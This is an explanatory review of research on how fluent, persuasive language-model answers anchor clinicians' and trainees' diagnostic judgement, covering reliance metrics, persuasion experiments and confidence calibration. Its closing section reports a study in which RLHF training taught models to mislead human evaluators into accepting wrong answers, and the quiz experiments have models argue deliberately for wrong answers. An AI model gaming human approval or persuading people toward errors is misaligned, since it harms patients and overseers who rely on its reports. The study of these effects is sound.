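# How persuasive arguments from language models affect the judgement of clinicians and trainees

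## What does it mean for a language model to anchor a clinician's judgement?

Doctors and medical students now put clinical questions to language models, AI systems such as ChatGPT that produce text. The answers include diagnoses, proposed tests and treatment plans, usually with reasons, and tend to sound confident whether or not they are right. Clinicians (qualified health professionals who make decisions about patients) can learn from a good answer but can also abandon a sound judgement for a bad one. Research on how that happens draws on two older ideas from psychology. Anchoring is the tendency for an early suggestion to influence a later judgement, even after other evidence has come in. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. The same questions arise for trainees (medical students and doctors still in supervised training), who have less experience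 against which to judge what they read.

### From findings to diagnosis

A clinician starts a diagnosis with findings from the patient's account, the examination and the first tests. The clinician summarises them in a short statement of the problem, keeping the features that best distinguish one disease from another, and uses it to draw up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings. The clinician revises the list as further test results make each condition more or less likely, until one explanation is well enough supported to act on, and should return to the list if the patient doesn't respond as expected.

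Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026), in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI*, describe a second-year emergency medicine resident who sees a young patient with several weeks of recurrent fevers, a recurrent rash, and pains that move from joint to joint. The resident has little experience of such cases and may turn to a language model for a differential diagnosis, a set of tests and a plan. Several diseases fit, including rheumatic fever, a heart valve infection, and Still's disease, an inflammatory disorder. Suppose the model puts Still's disease first and argues well for it. The resident orders a blood test for ferritin, which is usually high in Still's disease, and takes the raised result as confirmation, although infection can raise ferritin too. Nobody orders the blood cultures that would have pointed to the heart valve infection. Steroids, a common treatment for Still's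 disease, can make an untreated infection worse.

Doctors call this error premature closure, which means settling on a plausible diagnosis before properly testing the alternatives. The timing of the suggestion matters because the differential determines which tests the clinician orders, and so what evidence is available an hour later. If the model had suggested Still's disease after the cultures came back positive, the resident would have had a strong reason to reject it.

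Colleagues, referral letters and triage notes can also lead a clinician to stop considering alternatives too early. Hunton and colleagues describe how language models differ from older decision aids, which typically returned one fixed output such as a risk score. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and its answer depends on how the clinician frames the case. It sounds confident even when its internal certainty is low. The exchange is also private, so no colleague is there to signal doubt with a raised eyebrow or a follow-up question. Clinicians in earlier studies described "perking up" when something felt wrong, and then slowing down to think. A fluent answer can remove that discomfort without resolving the clinical question. This last claim is a conceptual argument based on research into how clinicians handle uncertainty. Later studies of wrong advice supply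 the experimental evidence it needs.

### Where clinicians meet model output

Some clinicians type a case into a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, often on a personal device and without their hospital's approval. Others use medical search tools, which look up journal articles and guidelines and return an answer with references. OpenEvidence is the most prominent of these in the United States. A growing number of tools are built into the electronic patient record. According to Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026), the New York hospital system Mount Sinai announced in March 2026 that it would offer OpenEvidence within the record to doctors, nurses and pharmacists.

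How a suggestion reaches clinicians affects how much thinking they have done before they see it. Anyone who types a case into a chatbot must first choose which facts to include, which requires some view of the problem. Some tools built into the patient record draw on the notes directly and put a recommendation into the workflow unasked. Hunton and colleagues suggest that this passive delivery could cut short the critical thinking a clinician would otherwise do, but they do not report this as a finding.

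Physicians' use of AI has grown fast. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that 81% of nearly 1,700 physicians surveyed by the American Medical Association (AMA) used AI in their work, against 38% in 2023 according to the AMA's own release. The survey counted AI of every kind, including billing and translation tools. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, and only 17% used AI for help with diagnosis. The exact share of physicians using AI is uncertain, because TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* reports the AMA's 2026 result as 72% of 2,051 physicians.

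Smaller surveys cover diagnostic use more directly. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026) surveyed clinicians who look after inpatients at one large American teaching hospital in August and September 2025. Of the 54 who replied, 36 used AI in clinical work. Of those, 31 used it to generate differential diagnoses and 26 to help confirm a diagnosis they already suspected, though most said they did so a quarter of the time or less. OpenEvidence was the main platform for 28 of them and ChatGPT for only four. The pattern was different in *Perceptions, knowledge and adoption of artificial intelligence in rheumatology*, a survey of British rheumatologists in which 78 of 173 respondents used ChatGPT. Asking for a differential invites an early suggestion from the model, but a clinician who asks for confirmation already has a diagnosis in mind,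 and the danger is that the model's output repeats it with better arguments.

The largest body of data comes from a JAMA study of 271 million queries to OpenEvidence, summarised in TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* The company supplied the data and employs three of the co-authors. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of physicians' queries, and treatment and management for 33.1%. About 70% of surgeons' queries concerned non-surgical topics, and 73% of anaesthesiologists' queries fell outside anaesthesiology. This matters for anchoring because clinicians often consult the tool about subjects in which they are less able to notice a mistake.

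An answer can cite references and still be wrong. Doctors interviewed in *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots* (Ruprecht, 2026) regard the specialised tools as more accurate than general chatbots because the tools search the medical literature. But Exame reports that in a comparison published in Nature Medicine in June 2026, three general-purpose models outperformed OpenEvidence and a rival medical tool on all three tests, which included 100 real questions from physicians. A letter in the same journal later questioned how widely the result applies, and neither side relies on evidence about patient outcomes.

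### Anchoring, automation bias and persuasion

Tversky and Kahneman introduced anchoring in 1974, when they showed that an irrelevant starting value drew people's later estimates towards it. The effect depends on what a person sees first, which can come from a machine, a nurse or a number on a slip of paper, with or without a reason.

Automation bias depends on the source being a machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where the user adopts incorrect output without critical evaluation, and errors of omission, where the user misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The resident who accepts Still's disease because the model suggested it makes an error of commission. If the model's list had left out heart valve infection and the resident had therefore never considered it, that would be an error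 of omission. Errors of omission are harder to catch because the output contains no false statement for the reader to doubt.

Persuasion works through the reasons given. It can sway a clinician who has already reached a view, and it can come from a human as easily as from a model. A second opinion should persuade by giving a sound argument for the right diagnosis. However, *Adjust for Trust* (2025), summarising earlier experiments, notes that users given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without closely examining their accuracy or logic.

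An experimenter can separate these influences by changing one thing at a time. Showing the same advice before or after clinicians form their own opinion tests for anchoring. Attributing identical text to a colleague or to a computer tests for automation bias. Removing the reasons while keeping the conclusion tests for persuasion. In daily practice the influences occur together, because the resident reads a machine's answer early and with an argument attached. Researchers also use the terms differently, and Rosbach and colleagues note that some authors treat anchoring as a facet of automation bias.

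A fourth term, deference, means adopting the model's answer, for whatever reason and whether or not it is right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses a measure that fits this definition, the switch fraction, which is the number of decisions a person changed to agree with the system divided by the number on which the two initially disagreed. A high switch fraction shows influence but not necessarily harm, because the system may have been right each time.

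The pathology experiment of Rosbach and colleagues illustrates how these definitions turn into measurements. Twenty-eight trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with an AI system's estimate in view. To measure automation bias, the researchers counted the cases in which a correct independent assessment gave way to an inaccurate AI estimate, and found a rate of about 7%. Anchoring called for a finer scale, because an expert can move part of the way. A common index is the weight of advice:

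weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, from 0 for no movement to 1 for complete adoption. An expert who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI estimate influenced the final figure nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Time pressure increased the AI estimate's influence, but the expert's own estimate still counted for slightly more. The system supplied a number without a written argument, so argument is unlikely to explain its influence.

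Giving advice about half the weight is generally reasonable when it is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, though people on average give outside advice only about 30%. A weight of 0.5 in the pathology task would therefore be alarming only if the experts moved as far towards bad estimates as towards good ones, and an average weight can't show whether they did. Diagnoses are also rarely numbers, so a clinician usually can't move partway towards the advice.

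### Two rates and a worked example

For diagnoses, researchers need to know whether clinicians change their minds in the right cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Two fractions capture how well a person avoids both. Schemmer and colleagues proposed them in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formal definitions. In clinical terms they are:

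**Correct adoption rate** = cases where the clinician was wrong, the model was right and the clinician switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the clinician was wrong and the model was right

**Correct resistance rate** = cases where the clinician was right, the model was wrong and the clinician kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the clinician was right and the model was wrong

Papers usually call the correct adoption rate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and the correct resistance rate relative self-reliance (RSR). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that both would ideally equal 1, meaning the clinician would accept every good correction and reject every bad one.

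An invented example shows how the rates affect accuracy. A doctor and a model each diagnose the same 100 cases. Both are right in 60, only the doctor in 10, only the model in 25, and neither in 5. The doctor then reads the model's answers and may revise their own. Both rates are 60%, and the advice changes nothing in cases where both were right or both were wrong.

| Who is right at first | Cases | Doctor right before advice | Doctor right after advice |
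|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the doctor | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Only the model | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 81 |

With the model, the doctor correctly diagnoses 15 cases they would have got wrong alone and misdiagnoses 4 they would have got right, so their total rises from 70 correct to 81. A trial that reported only average accuracy would record this as a clear success, without showing how serious the four new errors are. If they are missed heart valve infections and the 15 gains are minor complaints, patients may be worse off overall.

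Better accuracy is also weak evidence of good judgement. A doctor who tossed a coin at each of the 35 disagreements would get 77.5 cases right on average, above the original 70. One who always deferred would get 85, the same as the model, but would lose all 10 of the cases that only the doctor had right. One with perfect discrimination would get 95. These differences in judgement are clearer from the two rates than from the totals. Under coin-tossing or complete deference, the rates add up to 100%, because the doctor is as likely to switch to the model's answer when it is wrong as when it is right. In the example they add up to 120%, which indicates some discrimination, but not much.

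The same habits can make the doctor less accurate when the model is weaker. If the two middle rows are swapped, only the doctor is right in 25 cases and only the model in 10. With both rates still at 60%, the doctor gains 6 correct answers and loses 10, falling from 85 right to 81. Whether advice helps on average therefore depends on which of the two is more often right when they disagree, as well as on how carefully the clinician reads.

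Both fractions can be calculated only if the clinician commits to an answer before seeing the model's. A trial that gives a language model to only one of two groups of doctors can compare their average accuracy, but it cannot identify which judgements the model overturned. The rates also miss most errors of omission. When the clinician and the model both overlook a disease, the case falls into the row where neither is right, which is not part of either denominator.

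## How persuasive are arguments written by language models?

Most experiments on persuasion by language models have tested members of the public on political questions, and none of the studies below included clinicians. These studies are still useful because they compare models with skilled human persuaders under controlled conditions. A few also use questions with known answers, so researchers can measure how often arguments for a wrong answer persuade people.

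### Contests with debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with debating champions and professional fundraisers. Across four experiments, 6,923 online participants held text conversations with a persuader. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. Software randomly assigned them to a language model, a human persuader or a control chat on a non-political topic. The researchers instructed the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to argue by supplying information, and did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or a machine.

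Compared with the control chat, the models moved agreement by about 13 points. Every human group moved it less.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement against control (points) | Models' lead over this group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

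The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three later returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the model and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their messages became longer and contained more facts, but the debaters did not become significantly more persuasive, and the models still led by 4.1 points.

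Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. The models' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

Slowing the models also cut the number of checkable factual claims they made, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and model conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of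 0.05). The restriction changed length, speed and content together, so it can't show which mattered most, but the results are consistent with people responding to the amount of apparent evidence.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Afterwards they could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Relative to the control chat, the model raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

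These effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the political conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The decay is reassuring about lasting changes in political opinion, but less so about medicine, because a clinician may act on an answer within minutes.

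### More information, less accuracy

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), a larger study by an overlapping team, looked at what makes some models more persuasive than others. In the study, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation. There were no human persuaders, so the study compares models and instructions with one another.

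Reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved participants' opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 41% further. The larger effects in this literature come from several rounds of exchange, so they may not apply to clinicians who read only one answer.

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than how its developer trained it after the initial training. A tenfold increase in the computation used for initial training was associated with about 1.6 points more opinion change, while two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believed were the same size differed by 3.5 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Of the eight instructions the researchers tried, the most effective was to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as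 possible, and it outperformed instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values.

The researchers then used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from these conversations. On a sample of the claims, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers instructed the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For the combination of model, training and instruction that they estimated to be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

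When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, the share of inaccurate claims rose slightly but persuasion did not. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, they also found no sign that inaccurate ones made the messages more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims, since a model may run short of reliable ones. A persuasive answer can therefore contain more errors even when nobody has asked the model to deceive.

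### The average across earlier studies

Averaged together, however, older studies show no reliable difference between model-written and human persuasion. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 direct comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

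The results behind this average varied a good deal, and about three-quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The search for studies ended in May 2025, before the experiments with debaters and canvassers began. An analysis that combined five factors suggested that conversations give models more of an advantage than single messages do, but it was fitted to only 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may overfit. The meta-analysis is best read as evidence that older models, often limited to one short message, were about as persuasive as people.

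Later comparisons have favoured the models, though some were uneven. In an August 2025 trial, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that chatbots moved attitudes to immigration by 0.203 scale points, while a human advocate moved them by 0.135. However, the chatbots held interactive conversations, and the human appeared in a video of 30 to 60 seconds.

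Some small studies found that people barely changed their views. In *How Persuasive Could LLMs Be?*, Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025) showed ChatGPT's arguments on ethical topics to 62 people. Participants often accepted the benefits described, but their ethical concerns tended to persist and sometimes grew. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* by de Wynter and Yuan (2025), participants debated subjects, preferably ones on which they already held strong opinions. Only 11% reported changing their minds after debating a version of GPT-4 Turbo given formal debating rules, and 3% after debating ordinary ChatGPT. People who knew or suspected that they were dealing with AI were also more critical of its arguments. The percentages are imprecise because there were only 38 such debates. The result is still a reason not to assume that clinicians will be easily persuaded,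 since they know when they are consulting a machine and often already have a view of the case.

### Persuasion towards right and wrong answers

Researchers can mark quiz answers as correct or incorrect, which they can't do with political opinions. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people answer ten two-option questions, including trivia and forecasts, and paid them for correct answers. Of these people, 180 worked alone, and the others exchanged messages with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

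For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and only the persuader knew which it was. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not help. They were not allowed to search the web. A second experiment used DeepSeek v3, a partly different set of questions, and a separate group of people working alone.

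| Persuader | Accuracy working alone | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans for both right and wrong answers. When it argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose that answer 45.7% of the time, against 35.4% with a human persuader. The gap was smaller when it argued for the right answer, which they chose 88.6% of the time, against 85.1%. DeepSeek, tested in a later experiment, was significantly more persuasive than humans only for wrong answers. Quiz takers chose these 34.7% of the time, against 28.2% with a human persuader, on the types of question used in both experiments. The DeepSeek comparison is weaker evidence because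 its human results came from the earlier experiment, and participants were not randomly assigned between the two.

Wrong arguments had the larger effect partly because people who get 70% right on their own have 30 points to gain and 70 to lose. Claude's honest arguments reduced errors by about 41% (12.2 of 29.8 points), and its misleading ones reduced correct answers by about 22% (15.1 of 70.2 points). For human persuaders, the figures were 26% and 11%.

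These percentages correspond only roughly to the two rates defined in the previous section, because they compare separate groups of people. They suggest a correct adoption rate of about 41% and a correct resistance rate of about 78% for Claude. The two rates add up to 119% for Claude, 115% for the human persuaders and about 110% for DeepSeek, where blind deference would give 100%. By this measure, quiz takers had some ability to tell good arguments from bad, and it was about the same for Claude's arguments as for those of the human persuaders. Claude had more influence than the human persuaders, toward both correct and incorrect answers.

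If an argument from Claude for the right answer raises quiz takers' accuracy by 12.2 points and one for the wrong answer lowers it by 15.1, Claude's advice helps on average when it is right more than about 55% of the time. The quiz takers' own accuracy was 70%, so a model could be less accurate than its readers and still improve their score. This assumes that the model's errors are spread at random over the questions, as they were by design in this experiment. Real errors may cluster in unusual cases, where the reader is also unsure and a wrong argument could do more harm.

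### Growing wary

Claude's success rate, the share of answers on which it persuaded the quiz taker, started about 13 percentage points above that of human persuaders. This lead shrank by about one point with each further question. DeepSeek's lead started at about seven points and shrank by 0.8 points per question. The human persuaders' success rate did not fall during the quiz.

The decline came mainly from Claude's arguments for wrong answers. Quiz takers became less willing to follow these, by about 1.6 points per question, but their response to its arguments for right answers did not change significantly. Liu and colleagues also found that people who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time compared with 72.6% before. There was no comparable drop with human persuaders. Readers who catch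 a model in a clear mistake seem to discount what it writes next. This analysis was exploratory, so the explanation is less certain than the main result, and repetitive phrasing may also have contributed to the decline.

### When the model explains its own prediction

In the quiz, the researchers told the model which side to argue. Clinical tools usually give their own best answer and explain it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to that with 320 members of the public. Participants read a short table of facts about a person and judged either whether that person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of cases. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read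 a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but they led participants to follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong.

The more persuasive explanations may also have made it harder to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, though this result was exploratory. With 40 people in each of eight groups, the experiment may have been too small to detect modest changes in accuracy. The extreme version used exaggerated and manipulative language that clinicians are unlikely to see in a medical tool. Participants also learned after every case whether they had been right, and clinicians seldom get feedback that quickly in practice.

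### What carries over to medicine

Hölbling and colleagues suggest that overconfident output could anchor clinicians on incorrect decisions, but they had no data on clinicians to test this. The case for applying findings from persuasion experiments to clinicians has to rest on how closely each experiment resembles clinical work.

The political experiments are the least like clinical judgement. If a model moves someone 13 points towards a housing policy, that person may understand the issue better or may be judging it less sensibly, and the study's results can't distinguish the two. The political studies show that model-written arguments can persuade better than those of skilled people, and that members of the public are poor at noticing false claims in them. The quiz and the prediction task are closer to medicine because their answers, like a diagnosis, can be right or wrong. In both, people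 followed wrong advice as well as right advice.

Clinicians have expertise that these participants lacked. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. This suggests that knowledge gives partial protection, but results from informed voters are weak evidence of how a cardiologist would respond to arguments about the heart. The protection is also likely to be weaker for questions outside a clinician's own specialty, which the OpenEvidence data showed are common.

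Clinicians also have more at stake than the quiz takers, who lost a little money if they accepted a bad argument. A clinician who accepts one may harm a patient and have to answer for it. Higher stakes could encourage more careful checking, although Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure, which is common in clinics, increased the influence of an AI estimate on pathologists. Clinicians can also examine the patient, order a test or ask a colleague, whereas the quiz takers had no other sources of evidence. This should make wrong advice easier to catch, unless the advice has already influenced which tests the clinician orders.

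Developers build clinical tools to inform, while most of these experiments told the model to persuade, but the two aims can call for similar answers. The most persuasive instruction in the 2025 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues was to supply facts and evidence, which doctors also want from a medical reference. An answer dense with findings, drug names and trial results therefore has the feature most closely linked to persuasion in the political studies, even if it is meant to inform. Such answers tended to be less accurate in the political studies, but it is unknown whether this is also true of clinical tools, because a tool that searches the medical literature works differently from a chatbot arguing about politics from memory.

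The quiz differs from clinical use because its deception was deliberate. Claude was assigned an answer to defend and could choose its arguments to suit. A clinical model that gives a wrong answer has usually made a mistake, and its text may contain signs of doubt that a model told to persuade would leave out. But its reasons may also be as fluent as those for a correct answer. The quiz can't settle this, so its figures for wrong arguments shouldn't be read as estimates of how often a doctor would follow an unintended error.

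Doctors may also find it harder to develop the wariness that people developed in the quiz. Half of the arguments in the quiz were for wrong answers, and the instructions had warned people that the advice might not help. A doctor who uses a tool that is right nine times in ten has good reason to trust it and far fewer chances to notice its mistakes. Many of those mistakes will concern conditions the doctor knows little about, and the correct diagnosis may emerge weeks later in another department, or not at all.

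## Why can a wrong answer from a model sound right?

A language model writes its answer by repeatedly predicting a plausible next word. It does this for well-established facts and guesses alike, so both can appear in the same fluent medical prose. A junior doctor who doesn't know enough to answer often hesitates or gives reasons that don't fit together, which a listener can take as a warning. A model can be wrong without giving any such sign, even when nobody has told it to defend a wrong answer.

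### The same tone for facts and guesses

Doctors often hedge, using words such as "might" and "probably" to mark what they are unsure of. *The Clinical Fingerprint* (Ayadi, 2026) compared the tone of replies from doctors and three models to the same 200 patient messages from HealthCareMagic, a website where doctors answer questions in writing. Software scored how certain each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and counted the claims in each model's reply that contradicted the doctor's.

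| Source of the reply | Certainty score | Claims contradicting the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.75 | – |
| JSL-MedMNX-7B (Mistral with extra medical training) | 0.75 | 3.05% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 6.43% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | 2.74% |

Llama's answers sounded almost as certain as the doctors', although they contradicted the doctors more than twice as often as Mistral's did. One message concerned a boy with a five-day fever who was taking an antibiotic and decongestant nose drops. The doctor thought a virus was probably the cause and replaced the drops with saline. Llama's answer described the antibiotic as effective and recommended continuing all the current medication.

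The comparison is small, and its models are much smaller than those behind the main commercial chatbots. Ayadi also told each model to reply as an experienced physician, which may partly explain their authoritative tone. The count of contradictions depends on the doctor being right. It may also favour Mistral, because hedged claims are harder to contradict and Mistral hedged in 37.6% of its sentences, compared with about 26% for the doctors.

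The certainty scores are also averages over whole sets of replies. They show that a less reliable source can sound about as sure as a doctor, but not whether a model sounds equally sure when right and when wrong. Ayadi writes that models deliver guesses with the same confidence as established facts, but takes this from an earlier survey and did not test it.

Hedging doesn't always make an answer safer. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an article in eClinicalMedicine, describes a study of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Llama in which the chatbots suggested that heartburn was likely to be benign without considering the patient's history. The word "likely" makes that advice sound careful, but the advice would still falsely reassure a patient whose heartburn is really a heart problem.

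### Confidence that follows length and wording

Readers have to judge from the text alone how far to trust a model's answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 members of the US public could do this. Participants read a model's answer to a general-knowledge question, with its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Users don't normally see these figures.

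Part of the comparison concerned calibration, the match between how confident a person or model is and how often they are right. To measure it, the researchers grouped answers into bands by confidence and averaged the mismatches, giving more weight to bands that held more answers:

calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band × gap between average confidence and share correct)

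Suppose readers are 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 42 (70%) are right, and 60% confident in another 40, of which 20 (50%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 10 points. Weighted by each group's share of the answers, they give a calibration error of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 points.

The researchers also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Discrimination matters more than calibration for catching errors, because someone who is 55% confident in every answer from a model that is right 55% of the time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which answers to reject.

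| Model | Discrimination by the model's own confidence | Discrimination by readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (a small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but little of this information reached the readers. Readers were also less well calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions given to GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 this was mainly because the readers were overconfident. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference in calibration the calibration gap.

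In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. Openings such as "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence considerably. Longer explanations raised it but made readers no better at spotting errors. With GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words, a short one had 34, and a bare statement of the answer and its certainty had nine. Across the models, discrimination was not meaningfully different between long explanations (0.54) and bare statements (0.57).

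The size of the overconfidence may not carry over to everyday use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants accustomed to a more reliable chatbot would have looked overconfident for that reason alone. Most participants also knew little about the subjects, whereas clinicians would often know more. Participants' own multiple-choice answers matched the model's 82% of the time. When the answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%.

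### Lay readers and medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with medical advice in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They took 150 patient questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians then rated the accuracy of each model answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. Low-accuracy answers were generally those with mostly "maybe" or "no" ratings.

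Three groups, each of about 100 members of the public, read a selection of answers. The first group judged whether a doctor or an AI had written each one. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy model answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones, about the same as guessing. They were about as confident when wrong as when right. The second group rated the answers without knowing their source.

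| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Model, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Model, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Readers rated the low-accuracy answers at least as highly as the doctors' on all three measures, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Length is unlikely to explain the result, because all three kinds of answer averaged 40 to 47 words. Clarity may partly explain it, because readers found the doctors' answers harder to understand, and some of those answers were hurried and contained spelling mistakes.

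One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. This answer is easy to read and suitably cautious, but if the doctor is right, it points the patient towards the wrong operation.

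An answer could be labelled "low accuracy" because it was doubtful or incomplete, not only because it was wrong. The readers were imagining themselves as patients, and none took part as a clinician. In a third group, telling readers that a doctor had written the answers raised their trust in the high-accuracy model answers but not in the low-accuracy ones, so they may have had some sense of the answers' quality.

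In a small additional test, six physicians who did not know the source rated the model's answers about as accurate as the doctors', while three who did know rated the model's answers lower. With so few physicians, and different ones in each condition, this is at most a hint that doctors rate text lower when they know a machine wrote it, and it doesn't show how often they would miss an error.

### Training on human approval

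After a language model's initial training on text, developers commonly ask people to compare its answers, then train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the second model. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes answers more useful when people can recognise a good one, but it may reward answers that merely look good when they can't. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, according to research summarised in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

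Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested two small models for this effect. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. Thirty-five paid readers had the story in front of them and three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged output from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

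| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, scored by a model of judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, scored by a model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, scored by two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy. The evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the output produced after training, so carelessness doesn't explain the rise.

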